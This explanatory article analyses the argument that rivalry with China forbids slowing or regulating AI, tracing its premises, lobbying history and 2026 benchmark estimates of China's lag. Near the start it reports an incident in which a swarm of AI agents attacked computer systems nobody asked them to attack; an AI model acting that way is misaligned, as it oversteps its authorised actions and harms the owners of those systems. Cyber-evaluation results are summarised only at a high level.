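# Competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development or redistribute its gains

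## What is the argument from competition with China?

The competition argument is the claim that the United States must not slow or burden AI development, or redistribute its gains, because China would then take the lead. American politicians and technology executives use it against proposals as different as a halt to the training of new systems, safety testing, limits on data centres and taxes on AI profits.

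An exchange in September 2026 shows the argument in a simple form. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By that night, the heads of three rival developers, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

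Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied on the Sunday that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). He told reporters on the Tuesday that with a moratorium on development "we will lose our edge to China", and that this would have serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

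Amodei had asked for pacing, not a moratorium. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI below full speed, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. The term was already in use in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Johnson told the same reporters that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from its developers, though he also thought the companies could regulate themselves. So the two men were partly arguing about different measures, as often happens with the competition argument when one person proposes a measure and another rejects a bigger one.

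### The developers and the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main US companies that build them are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their counterparts in China include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba.

The lead is how far American frontier models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers will match today's best American model six months from now. This is a narrow definition. Bauschard points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a country can also lead in robotics, manufacturing, cyber defence or the everyday use of AI in its factories and hospitals, and that the same country need not lead in all of them.

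Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. In a paper that sketches two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says the democracies have a substantial lead in it. US export controls protect that lead by restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei called for tougher controls in his essay. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

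Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. An open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes an analysis in which the bank JPMorgan stresses how cheap these two models are to run.

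Knowledge can also pass from one developer to another without consent. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can do this without access to the stronger model's weights, by sending it many questions and training on the answers. This is different from stealing a trade secret, which is valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that the law protects against theft. Unpublished weights, training methods and chip designs can all be trade secrets.

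Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry. Redistribution means moving income, wealth or ownership created by AI from those who hold it to the wider public, through taxes, transfers or public shares.

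### Six premises

Written out in full, the case against any particular measure has six premises:

1. China is close enough that a modest slowdown would cost the United States the lead.
2. Losing the lead would do grave harm.
3. The proposed measure would slow American development enough to matter.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. No cheaper means would keep the lead.
6. The harm of losing the lead outweighs the harm that the measure would prevent.

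The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt the measure. Hardly anyone states all six parts of the argument. Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge and that the loss would hurt national security. He left his listeners to infer that China would carry on regardless, that the United States had no other way to stay ahead, and that a moratorium would not prevent something worse.

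Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 can go into a single sum. Let L be the present lead in months, d the delay that the measure causes to American developers, r the delay that China accepts in return, and k the months that the United States can gain by other means, such as better enforcement of export controls. Then

lead after the measure = L − d + r + k.

People who make the competition argument hold that this figure would fall to zero or below, or at least become uncomfortably low. To use invented numbers, a testing rule that caused a two-month delay would reduce a ten-month lead to eight months. A two-year halt would put China fourteen months ahead if it kept going, but would leave the lead at ten months if China also halted for two years. This arithmetic is crude, since a month of delay now may matter more or less than a month later, but it shows that nobody can settle one of the four premises without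 some view on the other three.

Premise 1 rests on an estimate of how good Chinese models are and how fast they are improving. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's January 2026 view that China is "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it. The size of a country's lead matters only relative to the length of the slowdown. A country ten years ahead could pause for one year at little risk. If it had no lead, its politicians would need an argument about catching up instead of one about staying ahead.

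People who hold premise 2 have different harms in mind. In the passage on China that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would be able to dominate democracies by force, for instance with AI-driven drones. He adds that, whatever China's intentions, such projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so the world could suffer from an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic's scenario paper argues that democracies have to lead because the leaders can shape the norms that govern AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. A reader who finds that prospect alarming already accepts something like premise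 2.

The severity of the harm depends a good deal on how long the lead would be lost. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line. They say AI knowledge leaks through publications, copied outputs and departing researchers, so any lead is temporary, and when the leader speeds up, the follower tends to speed up too. They still think an American lead is worth having, but they reject the idea that losing it would be permanent.

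Premise 4 has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, China would keep racing whatever the United States did. In the weak form, China might agree to slow down, but Americans could not rely on the agreement because they could not check that China was keeping it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might refuse to slow down, according to Qi, who cites a Reuters report. Reuters quotes even Johnson, who rejected the idea of a transnational regulator, as sure that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping need to "make commitments to one another" on AI.

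Premise 5 is easy to overlook because people usually present the argument as a choice between full speed and defeat. Amodei thinks the United States could also stay ahead by slowing China down. He wrote that stricter chip limits and related measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If he is right, k in the sum is large, and the United States can accept a larger d. An opponent of slowing AI development could reply that the country can tighten its export controls and still go at full speed.

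Any safety measure worth having lowers the chance of some disaster, but according to the competition argument it also raises the chance that China takes the lead. Premise 6 holds if the added chance of losing the lead, multiplied by the harm of losing it, is greater than the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm of the disaster. In an order that Arbel and Tokson quote, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, made nearly this claim about military AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The two law professors want that comparison made case by case, with costs and benefits counted on both sides, as regulators do for medicines or power plants.

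### How the argument changes with the measure

Premise 3 is about a particular measure, so no single competition argument works against every proposal. Four examples show how much the argument has to change from one proposal to the next.

With a total halt to frontier development, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because American models would not improve during the halt. The argument then depends on whether China would halt too and whether the halt would prevent something worse than a Chinese lead. Amodei accepts the competition argument against a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he says authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

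If a law requires developers to let outside experts test a model before its release, the delay depends on what the company may do in the meantime. If its engineers can keep training the next model during the tests, customers wait but research hardly slows. If the law also forbids the company to use the new model in its own research until the tests are over, progress slows more, and this effect grows as AI does more of that research. An opponent therefore has to show that testing delays the research itself, or that the paperwork and legal risk have the same effect. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a claim of this sort in 2025 when he warned against saddling AI developers with "European style regulations", in a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote. Amodei argued the opposite about a light rule that same year. He shared the aim of beating China, and wrote that a duty of transparency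 would "serve these shared aspirations, not hinder them", in a piece quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He therefore accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies premise 3 for that one measure. Johnson's support for auditors and transparency suggests that he does not expect them to lose the United States its lead either.

A ban on new data centres would slow AI development by limiting compute. Developers could keep training on the chips they already have, so the delay would build up over time, as planned sites failed to open and companies had to choose between training new models and serving their customers. Opponents of a ban need to show that compute limits American progress and that companies could not simply build in friendly countries instead. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on data-centre construction. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, replied in *Congress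 Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". He was addressing his own party, and he also called for action on lost jobs.

A tax on profits does not directly stop training runs or close facilities. The competition argument applies to it only if companies or their investors would respond by spending less on chips and research, or by moving the work abroad, and the effect would be large enough to delay frontier models. That depends partly on the tax's design. If companies can deduct what they spend on data centres, the tax falls more on payouts to shareholders than on development, while a charge on each unit of compute directly raises the cost of training. Premise 6 also changes, because the tax and the payments it funds are meant mainly to prevent hardship and concentrated wealth. An opponent therefore has to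 weigh the lead against those harms rather than against an AI disaster.

### Maximum speed, or a lead to spend on safety

People who agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous can still draw opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI, because they disagree about the purpose of a lead over China.

In the maximum-speed version of the argument, a longer lead is always better, and any delay is a loss even if the United States stays ahead. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan is an example. As quoted by Arbel and Tokson, it makes dominance in a global race its primary goal, on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Hegseth makes the military case with the phrase "speed wins". Johnson told a meeting of legislators and executives in March 2026 that America would win the race if industry did its part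 and "if government resists the siren song of control" (Elkind 2026, *Johnson says US will win AI race*).

The best reason for valuing every month is recursive self-improvement. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, the country whose systems reach that point first could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. On that assumption, even a short delay is dangerous, because nobody knows in advance which month will be decisive. Arbel and Tokson think this could create a durable lead, but they doubt that growth would be explosive enough, because chips, factories and electricity would still limit it.

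On the lead-for-safety version, the reason to have a lead is that it gives the United States time to slow down. Bauschard summarises Amodei's position as being that AI development in the democracies can slow down by the amount of the lead that American companies hold, and by no more. In the sum above, d can rise until the lead is nearly gone. Amodei thinks the delay would be worthwhile because an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. This is also why he asks for both slower American development and tighter export controls in a single essay, since holding China back gives the United States more time to slow down.

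Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, takes the idea further than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

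The same estimate of the lead can therefore push the two camps in opposite directions. If China is nine months behind, a supporter of maximum speed sees a rival close enough to justify hurrying, while Amodei sees up to nine months for safety work. If the lead disappeared, the two camps would differ less in practice, because there would be no time to use for safety work unless China also agreed to slow down.

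Chinese commentators tend to treat the distinction as a pretence. Several experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times said that the call to slow down and the refusal of a moratorium are both meant to contain China and keep American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that the slowdown would happen because, he said, the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

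## Who uses the argument, and against which laws?

American technology companies used the competition argument years before anyone drafted a law on frontier models. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the exchange, and *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, also describes it.

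The first officials to cite competition with China wanted help for the military, more spending and export controls, rather than less regulation. In 2019 Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Two years later a commission that Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. By then, companies had begun to cite the same rivalry to oppose laws that would restrain them.

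### National champions in antitrust and privacy law

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if senators restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to break up his company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

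According to the national-champions argument, AI research is so expensive that the country needs a few very large companies to pay for it, and a law that shrinks them helps their foreign rivals. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Mark Zuckerberg's deputy at Facebook, said that people also worried about the power of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up".

In 2021 the technology industry used this argument against a group of antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. The ACCESS Act would have made the largest platforms share data and work with competing services. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have severely restricted their purchases of other companies. In a white paper on national security, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and others objected that the shared data might reach foreign organisations, and that the limits on acquisitions would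 bind American companies but not foreign ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, describes the white paper in its study of the "AI race". Twelve former defence and intelligence officials made a similar case in a letter, and Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. Congress passed neither bill.

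President Biden answered the argument in a July 2021 executive order on competition. He wrote that the right response to foreign monopolies was more competition and innovation by companies of every size, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." The reasoning is that a dominant company tends to protect its existing business, while a newcomer has to offer something better.

The recent history of AI gives this reply some support. Arbel and Tokson recount that Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. But Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, points out that ChatGPT would not exist without Microsoft's early support and computing infrastructure. OpenAI's success is evidence against the idea that only an established champion can innovate,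 but its reliance on Microsoft suggests that very strict limits on deals between large and small companies could do some harm.

Since Sandberg made her comparison, China has taken antitrust action against its own largest companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which contradicts the claim that Chinese leaders leave such companies alone. Some scholars think Beijing aimed to bring private companies back under state control, so the crackdown is weak evidence that Chinese leaders believe in competition.

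Business groups used the same reasoning against privacy law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which never became law, would have given Americans national rights over the data that companies hold about them. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that it could make American companies less competitive during "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute replies that China has its own data-protection laws, though it grants that experts do not consider them sufficient and do not assume that the state enforces them well.

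### From a California safety bill to the ten-year moratorium

The first big fight over frontier models themselves came in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website that included the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had earlier written in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

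In Washington, an executive order from Biden required AI companies to report basic safety information. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was relying on premise 4, that China would not slow down in return, but his complaint also depends on premise 3, that the reporting requirement actually slowed companies down.

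That spring the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and the companies' replies are the fullest written record of how they use the argument. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which cited the country to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked Congress to override state laws that affect frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI said a "patchwork" of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Anthropic, which usually favours more regulation than its rivals, asked the government to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

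On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he warned against European-style regulations and said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, agreed that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

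The lobbyist had a reasonable point that complying with fifty states' laws means higher legal costs for a company than complying with one federal law. But this is an argument for a single national rule, and the moratorium would have suspended the state rules without replacing them with a federal one.

Later in July, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which aims for global dominance and again tries to discourage state regulation. The campaign against state laws continued. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race, and its head said that a rush of uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who support the industry's agenda and opposes policies that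 "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### Data centres and the replies to Amodei

By 2026 people were using the argument in disputes over local planning. State lawmakers were proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, because residents objected to noise, water use and electricity prices. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to win local approval first. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that politicians such as Bernie Sanders were "walking right into it".

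Trump gave similar warnings about China to people who wanted to limit data centres or slow AI down, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, went further at an event in early September. If China won, he said, "there is no day after tomorrow", and if it pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Taken literally, this settles premise 6 in advance, because no law's benefits could outweigh losing to China if nothing else would matter.

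Bessent spoke a few days before Amodei published his call for a slower pace, so he was not replying to it. Trump did reply, on 13 September. He wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that winning would help with the risks. On that view, speed does not reduce safety, so premise 6 needs no weighing. Trump also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, as Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

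Johnson's position was narrower. He told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if a slowdown would let China take the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson seems to object at least partly to government control, which is a respectable position but does not depend on China.

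Bessent's replies had the most caveats. On 15 September he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). He also said that laboratories should be held responsible for what they build, though the country had to stay ahead. A day later he was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by 3 October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while accepting that safe development and closer cooperation with China were desirable. His version of the argument requires the United States to stay ahead, but leaves room for legal liability and talks with China.

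### What researchers have found out about the lobbying

Transformer's investigation draws largely on a forthcoming academic paper by the investigation's author and three colleagues. They traced the argument through advertisements, testimony, policy submissions and officials' careers, and examined what the speakers stood to gain. For example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The data company Palantir, whose head called for American dominance, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

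These facts show who made the argument and who profited, but not that the argument led to the contracts, which the Pentagon might have signed anyway. The defeat of the ten-year moratorium also shows that an expensive campaign about China can fail. Transformer has a stake, which it discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip restrictions.

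Leach studied speech in Congress more systematically, by coding about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. One recurring theme was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build technology that carries the country's values and interests. Witnesses used it to argue for light rules, and several senators took it up. Leach illustrates the theme with quotations but does not count how often it occurred. Some of the examples are not about a race. One company head's warning against copying China's state-driven style of regulation, for example, is an argument about what good law looks like.

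Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reads executive orders, speeches and company submissions as evidence of a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", under which a country gives up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says the doctrine survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. His case against the doctrine rests on disputing three assumptions it needs: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation appreciably, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

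### Does the speaker's profit refute the argument?

Abiri is right to separate the two questions. If a company would say that a law helps China whether or not it did, the company's statement is no evidence either way. A listener should look for other evidence, not conclude that the law is harmless.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight, and some statements about export controls seem to be of this kind. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 to protect the American lead, although American chipmakers lost sales as a result. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic supports them. People therefore invoke the rivalry with China both for and against the same policy, so it cannot simply be a cover for whatever the industry wants. However, Anthropic's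 support is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company does not make its money from selling chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei's request for a slower pace goes further against his own company's interests, since it would delay Anthropic's models too.

Some people who believe the US is competing with China on AI also want more regulation. In a 2023 speech launching his plan to govern AI, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" in the technology. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and a critic of the data-centre boom, wants protections for children and workers "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

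Opponents of a slowdown also question the motives of those who call for one. Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' safety warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Bessent said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI laboratories, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). If a speaker's self-interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute the case for slowing down as well as the case against it.

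The slogan that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" is true only if safety testing would have delayed American developers by more than their whole lead. The slogan includes no estimate of that delay, and knowing who paid for it or what Andreessen Horowitz has invested in does not help to estimate the delay.

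## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. A six-month delay for safety would use up a three-month lead, but not an eight-month one.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

To measure the lag, a tester gives the best Chinese model a set of tasks and finds the date when an American model first scored as high. The lag is the time since that date.

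*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, using the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The first publicly available proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the measured lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

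A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. An average over many months will therefore usually be higher than a figure taken on a release day. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, before it published the weights (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Counting from the launch gives a lag of 52 days.

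The method is also backward-looking, because it gives the age of the American model that K3.1 Pro matched rather than the time Moonshot needs to match Claude Fable 5.2, the best American model on 3 December, which scored 368. These periods are equal only if both countries' models keep improving at the same pace.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap shrank to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. But a small percentage can correspond to a long delay. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best Chinese score at the end of 2025 was less than 6% below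 the best American one, but no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

### The main estimates

The US government's own figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), tested what was then the strongest Chinese model it had seen on nine benchmarks, or standard tests, covering cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

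p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score so far and measures how long ago an American model first beat it by more than one point. The longest lag in its data, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

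Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This is a fair stand-in for the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. Nine of the ten key open-weight releases since January 2025 listed in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, are Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of 8 index points. They put the lag at four months by looking back to the closed model with a matching score. But Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The estimates differ because the frontier rises in jumps, so soon after a big American release the gap can be large in points but short in months.

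Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It uses data from METR, which measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the open models are about 4.4 months behind.

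Anthropic's scenario paper *2028* (2026) puts American systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, but warns that such estimates are uncertain. It says stricter policies might achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
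| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | Top Chinese and American models | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Task lengths of open-weight and closed models | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

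### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was similar, 46% to 63%, on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

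Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate online and get into the training data. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them because the Chinese model did badly on them. Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 92% and 100%.

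*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones.

Chinese models do well on some private tests, though. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a private set of realistic office tasks (*Kimi K3*, 2026). K3 came second, with 1543 points to Claude Fable 5's 1574, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Moonshot ran every benchmark in its published results at maximum effort, which typically meant generating far more text than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do on similar tests.

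The ranking also depends on which American model is used for comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallies the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published and finds that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The same results could be used to claim that China had passed OpenAI or that it still trailed Anthropic.

K3's abilities were very uneven. It ranked first in front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see, on a leaderboard where people vote for the result they prefer. But The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%.

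K3 was also well behind in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' testing institutes, tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The most capable American models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while K3 never managed to do so. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

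That result went out of date quickly. The Next Web reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had left that material in. So a low cyber score can partly reflect a developer's choice to limit a model's hacking ability.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers in both countries also have private ones. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 but didn't release a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public until June. Measuring from Fable 5's release therefore understates the American lead by about two months. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models proprietary, which would mean that the open-weight comparisons overstate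 China's lag. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger. Private models matter most if AI is speeding up AI research, because developers can use them in that research before anyone else sees them.

### Better models or wider use

Bauschard points out that a lead in models is not the same as a lead in everyday use. Anthropic's scenario paper treats model capability and domestic adoption as separate fronts of the competition. It calls capability the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster. China's government has a programme for this, the AI+ Initiative.

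The estimates of the lag in months don't measure how widely the models are used. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in both performance and adoption, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Anthropic says businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones, though it has a commercial reason to stress this because it sells a closed frontier model.

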